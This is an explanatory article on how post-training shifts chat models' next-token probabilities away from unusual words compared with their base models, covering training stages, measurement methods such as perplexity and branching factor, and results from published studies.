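# Why instruction-tuned chat models give less probability to unusual words than their base models

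## How does a base model become a chat model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and answer in dialogue, which produces a chat model like those behind ChatGPT. Post-training makes a model far more useful, but it also changes the probabilities of words in general, and researchers have reported that unusual words lose probability to expected ones.

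### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. When a word is split into several tokens, its probability is the product of those tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before that token.

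For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that all the results are positive and add up to one:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The result is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

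A program writes text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, has the network compute a new distribution, and draws again. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At τ = 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" drops to 0.02. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so "all" goes from about 5.5 times as likely as "that" to about 30 times. At τ = 0.1, "all" rises to 0.95, and at τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Temperature is applied after the network computes the logits, and whoever runs the model can set it back to 1, whereas post-training changes the logits themselves.

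A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more, and in any given context nearly all of them are very unlikely. These unlikely tokens make up the tail of the distribution, and their combined probability can be significant. If 10,000 tokens each have a probability of one in 100,000, together they hold a tenth of the total, and the sampler will pick one of them about once every ten tokens. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this is why plain sampling from a language model tends to produce weird sentences, and why people sample at lower temperatures or cut the tail off. They have this reason to trim the tail regardless of how post-training changes it.

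### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining, the network predicts each token of real text from the tokens before it. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the average loss.

Average pretraining loss is lowest when a model gives a rare word its true probability. Suppose a word comes next 1% of the time in some context, and the model gives it probability p. When the word appears, the loss is −ln p. In the other 99% of cases, the probability given to the word adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss, even if the model handles everything else perfectly. The average of these losses is 0.092 at p = 0.0001, 0.056 at p = 0.01 and 0.127 at p = 0.10, and its minimum is at exactly p = 0.01. The same holds for any number of possible continuations. If their true frequencies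 are q(i), the average loss −Σ q(i) log p(i) is smallest when every p(i) equals q(i). Giving a word almost no probability leads to an especially large loss when the word does appear, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Real models only approximate this ideal. Most long contexts occur just once in the training text, so the network has to infer frequencies from similar contexts. The training text also differs from human writing at large. Developers filter web text for quality and toxicity, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that toxicity filters often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. Some unusual language is therefore already scarce in the base model's training data.

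### The stages of post-training

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Either response could plausibly follow the request on a web page. A base model can also answer questions when the layout makes an answer likely. For example, after "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and "A:", the token "Charles" is probable because the web is full of lists of questions and answers. Post-training makes the model answer by default, even without such a layout.

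Developers usually start with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect instructions paired with written answers and continue training the model with the same loss as in pretraining, but computed only on the answer. This training raises the probability of the reference answer given the instruction. Many of these answers are very short. In one of the textbook's examples, the instruction is to give the sentiment of a disappointed review, and the whole answer is "Negative".

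The next stage is preference training, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. It then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the distribution of a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. It aims to widen the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, an aim that *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes as common to preference methods of this type. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other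 one, so it can still be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin quote from a public dataset, the preferred answer claims that all bottled foods in the US are called smoothies.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It trains the model so that more of its own answers pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution to a mathematics problem. The check can also concern form, such as whether an essay contains certain keywords or exceeds a given length.

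The open Tülu 3 recipe follows this order. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a version of it that uses instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR on mathematics problems and prompts with checkable constraints. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training, describes the three stages as teaching form, taste and judgment. The order is a convention, and model families differ in which stages they use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that companies rarely go through the pipeline just once, since they keep updating their preference data, reward models and safety policies.

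These objectives affect rare words differently. Instruction tuning still trains the model to match word frequencies, but those of a much smaller and more uniform set of answers. In RLHF and RLVR, the model writes an answer and receives a score for it, and the score doesn't reward using unusual phrasings as often as people do. Developers can add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its earlier distribution, and some also mix pretraining updates into preference training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that OpenAI's early RLHF models got worse on standard benchmarks, and that mixing in pretraining updates reduced this decline without making labellers like the answers less.

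### The chat template

A chat model's input must show who wrote each message, so developers use a chat template, a fixed layout that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documents a widely used layout from OpenAI. Each turn consists of an opening marker, the name of a role (system, user or assistant), the message and a closing marker. The system turn holds standing instructions, which the developer writes and the user normally doesn't see. When a user sends a question, the software wraps it in this layout and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates tokens until it produces the closing marker.

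A chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, as its base model does. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers, calls this the critical insight. But in ordinary use, the text a chat model continues is different. Every word of its answer is conditional on role markers and often on a system message, a context quite unlike a page of a novel or a forum thread. Hugging Face warns that two chat models may expect different layouts even if they started from the same base model.

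### The FLAN recipe of 2021 and 2022

Early instruction tuning relied heavily on datasets that researchers had built for other purposes, and one of these efforts deliberately narrowed the next-token distribution. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a 137-billion-parameter Google base model. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, covering twelve groups of tasks that included translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and tuned the model on them. They named the tuned model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

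To rewrite the examples, the team wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, with a slot in each template for the original example. These are unrelated to the chat templates above. O'Connor (2025), in *Instructions and Alignment*, a set of course slides, shows a typical one, which gives a premise, asks whether we can infer a hypothesis from it, and ends with "Yes, no, or maybe?" Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that a sentiment dataset could also produce requests to write a film review. The reference answer came from the original dataset. For a classification task it was a label of a word or so, and no answer could exceed 256 tokens. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, compared with 2.49 trillion in the pretraining collection.

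Instruction tuning was enough to change the model's behaviour markedly. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It gained least on tasks that resembled pretraining. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, which mostly involved finishing a sentence or passage, FLAN beat its own base model on only three. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short passage, accuracy went from 57.0% to 56.4%. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning does not help when instructions are largely redundant. These scores measure choices among given endings, so they don't show what happened to the probability of rare words.

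Wei and colleagues deliberately narrowed the model's choice of words in classification tasks. The usual method at the time was to compare the probabilities of, say, "yes" and "no" as the next word and take the higher one. But there are many ways of saying "yes", and they may draw probability away from the word itself. Suppose a model gives 0.20 to "Yes", 0.15 each to "Yup" and "Definitely", 0.10 to "Absolutely" and 0.25 to "No". The method records a "no", even though the model gives agreement a total of 0.60. The team therefore added the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers to the end of each classification prompt. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI safety, called the problem "probability splitting", by analogy with vote splitting. According to the newsletter, a model trained with these lists should quickly learn that the next word always comes from the list,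 and stop giving probability to anything else.

As early as 2021, researchers were training a model to move probability from many acceptable wordings onto one. They had a sensible reason, and the training applied to prompts that listed the options. It was less clear how much splitting probability among wordings had hurt accuracy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) later studied the same problem, using "bath" and "bathtub" as an example of two forms that share one meaning, and still treated the damage to measured accuracy as a hypothesis that needed better tests.

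A year later, Google researchers first used a larger Flan collection in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) then tested which parts of it mattered. The larger collection held 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples, up from 62 tasks and 4.4 million in the first version, and added dialogue, computer programs and worked reasoning. Removing dialogue from an evenly weighted mixture lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, only from 47.3 to 47.1. The templates now sometimes listed the answer options and sometimes left them out. This matters for rare words because the reference answer was still the dataset's own label when the options were left out, so the model had to learn to favour the expected wording with nothing in the prompt to indicate it.

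FLAN-style training is now outdated. Longpre and colleagues already named synthetic data, open-ended dialogue and human feedback as the new directions, and O'Connor's slides describe using language models to help with every step of making instruction data, including writing the answers. The FLAN models are still useful evidence because they show what instruction tuning with short answers does without preference training.

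### The claim

The claim is that, given the same context, a chat model assigns less probability to a word that is unusual in that context than a base model from the same family does. "Wasn't" is an everyday word, but it would be strange after "So long and thanks for", while a botanical term may be predictable in a botany textbook. Comparing models within one family matters because they share their pretraining, so a difference between them points to post-training as the cause. Since probabilities must add up to one, any probability removed from unusual words goes to other words. The size of the shift depends on the measure, the kind of text, and which of the stages above the chat model has been through.

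## How is a loss of probability on uncommon text measured?

Researchers look for this loss in five main ways. They check how well a model predicts text that people wrote, how spread out its next-token distributions are, how many tokens keep more than a negligible probability, how much its answers to one prompt vary, and how far its choices are from a distribution known in advance. These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of models, because probability can move in more than one way.

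### An example with four words

Suppose a base model gives probability to only four next words after "The sea was", and two imaginary chat models are made from it. Chat model A squares the four probabilities and divides each square by the sum of the squares. Chat model B keeps the original four probabilities but assigns them to different words.

| | Base model | Chat model A | Chat model B |
|---|---|---|---|
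| blue | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.15 |
| calm | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.50 |
| grey | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.30 |
| pewter | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.65 | 1.17 | 1.65 |
| Average surprisal on base-like text (bits) | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.15 |

The surprisal of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, or −Σ p log₂ p. "Base-like text" is text in which the four words follow "The sea was" exactly as often as the base model predicts.

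Model A shows sharpening. The most likely word gained probability and the others lost it. "Pewter" lost the largest share, falling to about a seventh of its earlier value. The words' ranking by probability stayed the same. Squaring probabilities has the same effect as halving the temperature, so sampling from A at a temperature of 2 would restore the base model's probabilities.

Model B shows shifting. Its entropy is still 1.65 bits, but "calm" has replaced "blue" as the most probable word. Its average surprisal on base-like text rises to 2.15 bits, more than A's, even though the probability of "pewter" has not changed. Adjusting the temperature could not turn B back into the base model, because temperature does not change how the words rank by probability.

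Post-training can concentrate probability on one answer and also change which answer is most likely. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability that models give to each number when a prompt asks for a random integer from 1 to 30. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, gave its highest probability, 0.178, to 17. The chat version gave 0.993 to 15 and almost nothing to 17.

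The claim about chat models concerns words that are unusual in their context, such as "pewter" after "The sea was". "Pewter" is also rare in English generally, but counting rare words in a model's output doesn't test the claim, because a chat model that called the sea pewter in every answer would use a rare word each time and have almost no variety.

### Perplexity on human text

To measure perplexity, researchers calculate a model's average pretraining loss on a fixed human text and take the exponential. Nobody samples anything. For a text of T tokens,

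perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 8 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. On base-like text, perplexity is 3.13 for the base model in the example, 3.58 for A and 4.42 for B.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to compare Llama 2 and OLMo base models with chat models that developers made from them by preference training. Its nine collections of text include Wikipedia, scientific papers and conversations with assistants. It also uses news stories and papers that appeared after the models were developed, which the models couldn't have memorized.

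Perplexity is the most direct of the five measures because it is calculated from the probability of words that people really wrote. But it averages over all words, so it can hide what happens to unusual ones. From the base model to model A, the surprisal of "blue" falls from 1.00 to 0.55 bits while that of "pewter" rises from 4.32 to 7.19, so the gain on the common word offsets part of the loss on the rare one. Model B has the worst perplexity of the three, even though it gives "pewter" no less probability than the base model does. A higher perplexity shows that a chat model predicts human text less well, but researchers have to measure the surprisal of unusual words separately to learn whether the loss falls on them.

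Li and colleagues also used the Shannon Game, a test that doesn't use the size of the probabilities and instead counts the wrong tokens that a model ranks above the right one. They applied it to the last words of story passages. On base-like text in the sea example, the base model and model A would both have an average score of 0.75, and model B would average 1.30. The game therefore detects shifting but not pure sharpening.

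### Entropy and the branching factor

Perplexity depends on someone else's text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, point out that it measures a model's fit to a dataset, and not the breadth of what the model itself would write. For that they use the branching factor, the exponential of entropy per token:

B = exp( H(Y₁ … Y_N | x) / N )

Here x is the prompt, N is the number of tokens in the answer, and H is the entropy of the whole answer, in natural-log units. The name "branching factor" comes from picturing all possible answers as a tree that forks at every token. A tree with B branches at each of N steps has Bᴺ endpoints, so ten tokens allow about 59,000 equally likely texts with a branching factor of 3, but only 1,024 with a factor of 2.

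Nobody can list every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt. For short answers, they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and averaged it. For long ones, they used the average surprisal of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation and approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer. They found that chat models typically have a half to a fifth as many effective choices as base models.

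In the sea example, the branching factor is 3.13 for the base model, 2.25 for A and 3.13 for B, so it detects sharpening but not shifting. It is also not very sensitive to the far tail. If the base model took 1% of its probability from the four words and spread it evenly over a thousand others, its branching factor would be 3.51. If post-training then removed all thousand, the branching factor would fall only to 3.13.

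### Counting tokens above a threshold

A simple count of possible words would show that change clearly, as a drop from 1,004 to four. Li and colleagues counted the vocabulary tokens to which a model gave a probability above 10⁻⁸ and averaged the count over many positions. They did this once with human passages as the context and once with the model's own writing. The two contexts can give different results for the same chat model, so a count means little unless the researcher also reports the context.

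A token at this threshold would turn up about once in a hundred million draws. The count shows how far the tail extends, but it is a poor measure of how often a reader would meet an unusual word. If the probability of "pewter" falls from 0.05 to 0.007, the count doesn't change, although someone who reads many answers would notice the difference. Li and colleagues therefore also added up the probabilities of the most likely token, the two most likely, and so on.

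### Variety across repeated answers

Companies often let outsiders see only the text a model generates, or the probabilities of a few top tokens. In that case, researchers can send the same prompt many times and compare the answers.

Lexical measures compare the wording of a model's answers. One is the share of distinct n-grams, which is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. Another is Self-BLEU, which scores each answer by how many of its n-grams also occur in the other answers and averages the scores, so a high Self-BLEU means low variety.

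Semantic measures compare the meaning. A separate network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, averaged this distance over every pair among M answers:

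D = 2 / (M(M − 1)) · Σ d(eᵢ, eⱼ), with the sum over all pairs i < j

A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, collected 16 answers per prompt from versions of the open model Olmo 3. On story prompts, a length-adjusted measure of distinct n-grams, which tracks variety in wording, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a version trained to reason before answering. The average embedding distance, which tracks variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Both measures are needed to see both changes, but neither measures the probability of unusual words.

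Sampling also misses rare events. In the sea example, "pewter" would be missing from a set of 16 answers 44% of the time for the base model and 90% of the time for model A. One set of answers to one prompt isn't enough to tell the two models apart reliably, so researchers average over many prompts.

### Distance from a known target

For most prompts nobody knows what the right distribution is. For a few the prompt settles it. A request for a random number from 1 to 10 calls for a probability of 0.1 on each, and a request to simulate a biased coin gives the odds. Researchers can then calculate the total variation distance between the model's distribution p and the target q:

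TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The result is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. In the sea example, the distance from the base model is 0.18 for A and 0.35 for B.

Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ, but not whether the less likely outcomes gained or lost probability. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between two options with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. It chose the first option every time, so the distance was 0.30 and the less likely option lost all its probability. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, described a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and a small chat model gave heads a probability of 0.678. The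 distance was 0.673 because the model gave the rare outcome far too much probability.

Small samples inflate the distance. A perfect random generator that draws 100 numbers from 1 to 100 will miss about 37 of them, and its measured distance from uniform will be about 0.37. Arabi and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the distance expected from a perfect generator with the same number of draws, and called the remainder excess TV. Ansari avoided the problem by computing each number's probability directly from the model.

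*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applies a similar idea to free text, with a set of human answers as the target. It uses the energy distance, which treats answers as points in space. After further training, this distance changes by 2ΔC − ΔV, where C is the average distance between human and model answers and V is the average distance among the model's own answers. The energy distance can grow because the model's answers moved away from the human ones, which the first term measures, or because they bunched together, which the second term measures. For whole answers, this roughly corresponds to the split between shifting and sharpening.

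### What can distort a comparison

The share of distinct n-grams falls as answers get longer, because a long answer is bound to repeat common words such as "the". Cheng and colleagues found that chat models generally wrote longer answers than their base models, so an unadjusted share can make chat models look less varied than they are. They add that length also causes problems for embeddings, because a long answer has to fit into the same fixed list of numbers as a short one.

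Dividing by length doesn't fully solve this. Cheng and colleagues imagine a model that writes two words half the time, each chosen from 100 equally likely options, and ten words the other half, each chosen from two. The model has about 14 effective choices per word if every answer counts equally, but only about four if every word does. They propose a measure called Canopy Entropy that includes uncertainty about length. Position also matters, since Yang and colleagues observed that the branching factor usually declines as an answer goes on.

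**Sampling settings.** People who sample from models often use nucleus sampling, also called top-p. It keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. Li and colleagues show how much this matters. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from the largest Llama 2 model and its chat version, and calculated the share of distinct three-token sequences:

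| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29% | 38% | 51% | 68% | 87% |
| Chat model | 24% | 27% | 29% | 33% | 40% |

The gap between the models is 5 percentage points at p = 0.6 and 46 at p = 1.0. A researcher could report either gap using the same models and prompts.

Using the same settings for both models is fairer, but it can still hide the tail. Yang and colleagues used p = 0.9 and calculated entropy after the cut. At that setting, neither the base model in the sea example nor model A would ever write "pewter". Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and p = 0.95 for every model, which would also exclude "pewter", although the developers of Olmo 3 recommend a temperature of 1 for the base version. Such comparisons can show that the likelier choices have narrowed, but not what happened to words below the cut. Ansari had the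 full probabilities, so he could check the effect of the cut. At a temperature of 1 and p = 0.95, nucleus sampling added a median of only 0.035 to the total variation distance, so most of the concentration he measured was already in the models.

Prompt format affects every measure of variety because base and chat models may treat the same prompt as different tasks. A base model may continue a request instead of answering it. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, base models often wrote nothing when a programming prompt ended with the symbol that closes a block of code, so the team had to delete the symbol. Chat models given an unfinished sentence to complete often commented on it or asked what the user wanted. A measured difference in variety may therefore reflect a difference in task rather than in how many words each model would use for the same task.

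The chat versions of Qwen3 normally begin with a marker that opens a section of reasoning. Ansari found that in the smallest one this marker had a probability of 0.99965, which left almost no probability for a digit in first place. He closed the reasoning section in advance and began each chat model's answer with "Answer: " so that a number would come next. The base models were given two solved examples instead. This lines up the position of the answer, but the two prompts still differ. Researchers can avoid that difference by giving both models the same plain text, as in most perplexity tests. Doing so isolates the change in the network's weights, but it removes the template the chat model was trained on, so the test is further from what users get.

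Perplexity depends partly on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total surprisal of 12 bits, but one cuts it into four tokens and the other into six. The averages are 3 and 2 bits per token, so the perplexities are 8 and 4, although both models gave the sentence the same probability. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes how a model can get a misleadingly low perplexity on a script that was not in its training data, because its tokenizer breaks the text into many tiny pieces. The branching factor and the threshold count have the same weakness, since both are computed token by token.

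A common remedy is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (average loss per token / ln 2)

In the example above, both models would now get the same score. But *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) argues that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, contrary to a widespread view. A different tokenizer changes both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits a model needs for each token, so part of the difference between two models' scores may still come from their tokenizers.

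When a base model and a chat model share a tokenizer, they assign probabilities to the same list of tokens, so researchers can compare the probabilities token by token. They must still add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing a word. In most tokenizers, "17" with a space before it and "17" without one are separate tokens, and the prompt's format affects which one gets more probability. Ansari added the two probabilities together and warned that counting only one gives a plausible but wrong result, with no sign of the mistake.

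## Do chat models find unusual human words less likely than base models do?

On average, chat models give the words in human-written text less probability than their base models do. But that average includes both common and unusual words, and no published study seems to have measured how much probability individual unusual words lose. The evidence that chat models find unusual words less likely is indirect, and some of it limits that claim.

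In most of these tests, neither model wrote the text, so the chat model can't make the text easier to predict by steering toward phrases it gives high probability.

### Perplexity on human text

The central study, now an older one, is by Li and colleagues. It compared Llama 2 with two chat models built on it, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and compared OLMo with its own chat version. The chat models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text, which ranged from web pages to conversations with assistants.

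Post-training moves a model away from web text, so the rise on web pages is unsurprising. The rise on conversations is more informative because developers train chat models for conversation, although preference training rewards good answers rather than accurate prediction.

Li and colleagues tested whether the chat models could quickly regain the ability to predict ordinary text. They gave the base and chat models the same extra training on each collection, then measured perplexity again. The chat models still had higher perplexity, even on conversations, though the test leaves open whether much longer training would close the gap.

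The chat models also ranked words worse. On the story passages of the Shannon Game, the smaller Llama 2 model placed an average of 7.62 wrong tokens above the right one, and its chat version placed 9.99. For the largest model, the average rose from 6.18 to 8.64. Sharpening alone doesn't change the ranking, so post-training must also have reordered the candidates.

The largest model's results hint that post-training made it worse at predicting less expected words, while barely changing its performance on the words the base model found easiest. Its first guess was exactly right in 67.6% of cases before post-training and 66.5% after. Wrong guesses come only from passages where the first guess missed, so if both scores cover the same passages, the average number of wrong guesses on a missed passage rose from about 19 to about 26.

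Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, give exact perplexities for five more pairs. They used two English collections for which other researchers had recorded how long people took to read each word: the Dundee Corpus and the Natural Stories Corpus. They calculated perplexity per word, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable:

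| | Dundee, base | Dundee, chat | Stories, base | Stories, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.4 | 153.5 | 45.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.3 | 123.4 | 41.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.3 | 112.1 | 37.6 | 52.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 97.9 | 131.5 | 49.6 | 63.0 |
| Falcon 40B | 77.7 | 92.5 | 41.5 | 47.3 |

Perplexity rose in all ten comparisons, by 14% to 101%. A doubling, as in the first row, means one extra bit of surprisal per word, so the chat model gave a typical word about half the probability that the base model did. The numbers are high partly because the models had only the current sentence as context.

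Kuribayashi and colleagues left out the first and last word of every sentence, so the loss in the table comes from the words in between. Chat models tend to predict phrases such as "Sure, here is my answer" at the start of a sentence, which alone could have raised their perplexity. The study also includes GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and one GPT-3.5 model predicted both collections better than the GPT-3 model listed next to it. However, those two are not a base model and its chat version, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of post-training.

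*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the newer OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, though it tests something slightly different. It compares the surprisal of human writing with that of the model's own continuation. Instruction tuning significantly widened the gap between the two in 18 to 20 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, depending on the measure. On the New Yorker dataset, the gap in average surprisal grew from 2.18 to 3.02 for the 7B version of OLMo 2, but only from 2.15 to 2.32 for the 32B version. For the 32B version of OLMo 3, it grew from 2.16 to 3.00. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B barely changed.

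In 18 of the 22 combinations, the model's own continuation became significantly more predictable, which would widen the gap between it and human text even if human text were no harder to predict than before. So the result agrees with the earlier perplexity tests but doesn't fully replicate them.

### More tokens above the threshold

Li and colleagues also found that, with human text as the context, both the 7B and 70B chat models gave a probability above 10⁻⁸ to slightly more tokens than the base models did. The count fell well below the base models' only when the chat models were continuing their own writing. These results don't fit the simple explanation that chat models have lost words.

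A chat model can predict human text worse and still have a slightly wider tail because the two measures weight tokens differently. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the word the writer used. The count weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including thousands that almost nobody would write at that point.

Suppose the writer's word is "pewter", and post-training cuts its probability from 0.05 to 0.01. Its surprisal rises by 2.3 bits, which worsens perplexity. The count of tokens above the threshold stays the same, because 0.01 is still a million times the threshold. Now suppose post-training also raises 5,000 very unlikely tokens from 5 in a billion to 20 in a billion each, which moves them above the threshold. The count rises by 5,000, but together those tokens gain only 0.000075 in probability, less than a five-hundredth of what "pewter" lost. The rest of that lost probability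 can go to an expected word such as "blue".

The count therefore rules out the claim that post-training wipes out the whole tail in every context. Words that a person might plausibly choose could still lose probability while nearly impossible ones gain a little. Li and colleagues describe the chat models as slightly more uncertain on human text, and greater uncertainty spreads some probability across many words. They did not report how much probability sat in the middle range, say between one in ten and one in a hundred thousand, where most words that a reader would call unusual probably fall.

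*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested a narrow kind of prompt, one that names the possible answers, such as a choice between red and blue, and summed the probability that each model gave to those answers. Except in two cases on one set of prompts, chat models gave them significantly more total probability than their base models did, so they must have given less to all other tokens combined.

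On these prompts, though, nearly every other token would be wrong. A chat model that gives less probability to "seventeen" when the choice is between red and blue has understood the prompt better, so the result can't show what happens to an unusual word that would have been a good choice.

### Plausible and implausible sentences

A word can be unusual because it makes a sentence describe an unlikely event. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested such cases in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They compared 7B base and chat versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT on about 2,000 sentences, in pairs that differ in only one respect. In one set, the last word changes, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". In the others, two nouns swap places, which gives an impossible event ("The laptop bought the teacher") or an unlikely one ("The boy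 tutored the nanny").

The researchers added up the log-probabilities of each sentence's tokens and counted how often the plausible version scored higher. Post-training had little effect on accuracy. On the pairs where only the last word differs, Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.91 to 0.93, Falcon's fell from 0.92 to 0.91, and MPT's stayed at 0.93. The largest change was on the hardest set, the unlikely events with two people, where Mistral's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.73. Only three of the nine comparisons showed a significant change, and two of those were declines.

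On the hardest set, two of the three chat models were worse than their base models at separating sentences about likely events from sentences about unlikely ones. They should have done at least as well if post-training had taken probability mainly from unlikely events. Kauf and colleagues traced much of the difference to sentences in the active voice, which suggests that the chat models' probabilities depended on surface features of the wording as well as on how plausible the event was.

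Their second experiment comes closest to testing single unusual words. It uses 100 items built around a target word, such as "beak" in "The girl had a little beak", which is strange unless an earlier sentence explains that the girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween. Adding the explanation raised the word's probability in 93% to 95% of items, for both base and chat models. The chat models were slightly less likely to give the word more probability after the explanation than after a sentence that was also about the girl but explained nothing. The share of items in which they did so fell from 97% for the base model to 90% for the chat model with Mistral, from 98% to 96% with Falcon and from 99% to 95% with MPT.

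So a chat model can still give an odd word more probability when the context calls for it. But these scores record only which of two probabilities is larger, so they would be the same even if post-training had cut the probability of "beak" tenfold in every context. The experiment used the right kind of word, but the published scores don't show how much probability it lost.

### Human reading times

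People generally take longer to read words that are harder to predict. Psychologists use this to check whether a model gives low probability to the same words that surprise human readers. The usual method is to predict reading times from each word's length and frequency, then add the model's surprisal and see how much the prediction improves.

Kuribayashi and colleagues compared how well the chat and base models in the five pairs in the table above fitted reading times. With surprisal as the predictor, the chat model fitted better than its base model in eight of ten comparisons. With entropy, the chat model's fit was more often worse, especially for Llama 2. They found no consistent effect in either direction.

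Among base models, higher perplexity usually goes with a better fit to reading times, and some of the best fits in the study came from the smallest and weakest models. Given how much the chat models' perplexity had risen, they should have fitted reading times better than they did, even with the eight improvements. Their fit was below the trend for base models in 32 of 34 combinations of model, measure and collection. Telling the chat models to complete the sentence did not change this.

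One explanation for the trend among base models is how they treat rare words. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) recounts work by Oh and Schuler, who found that stronger models give infrequent words lower surprisal, and therefore higher probability, than weaker models do, especially nouns and adjectives. As a result, the stronger models underestimate how long people spend on those words. Chat models usually fit reading times worse than base models with the same perplexity. If post-training reversed part of the effect of better pretraining and made the model more like a human reader, the two should fit about equally well.

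The same split by word frequency would help settle the question for base and chat pairs, but nobody seems to have published one. A researcher could have both models score the same text, sort the words by how unusual they are, and compare surprisal within each group. The sorting should use word frequency, human guesses or a third model. Sorting by the base model's own surprisal would fill the unusual group partly with words to which the base model gave too little probability by chance, making the chat model look better on that group than it is.

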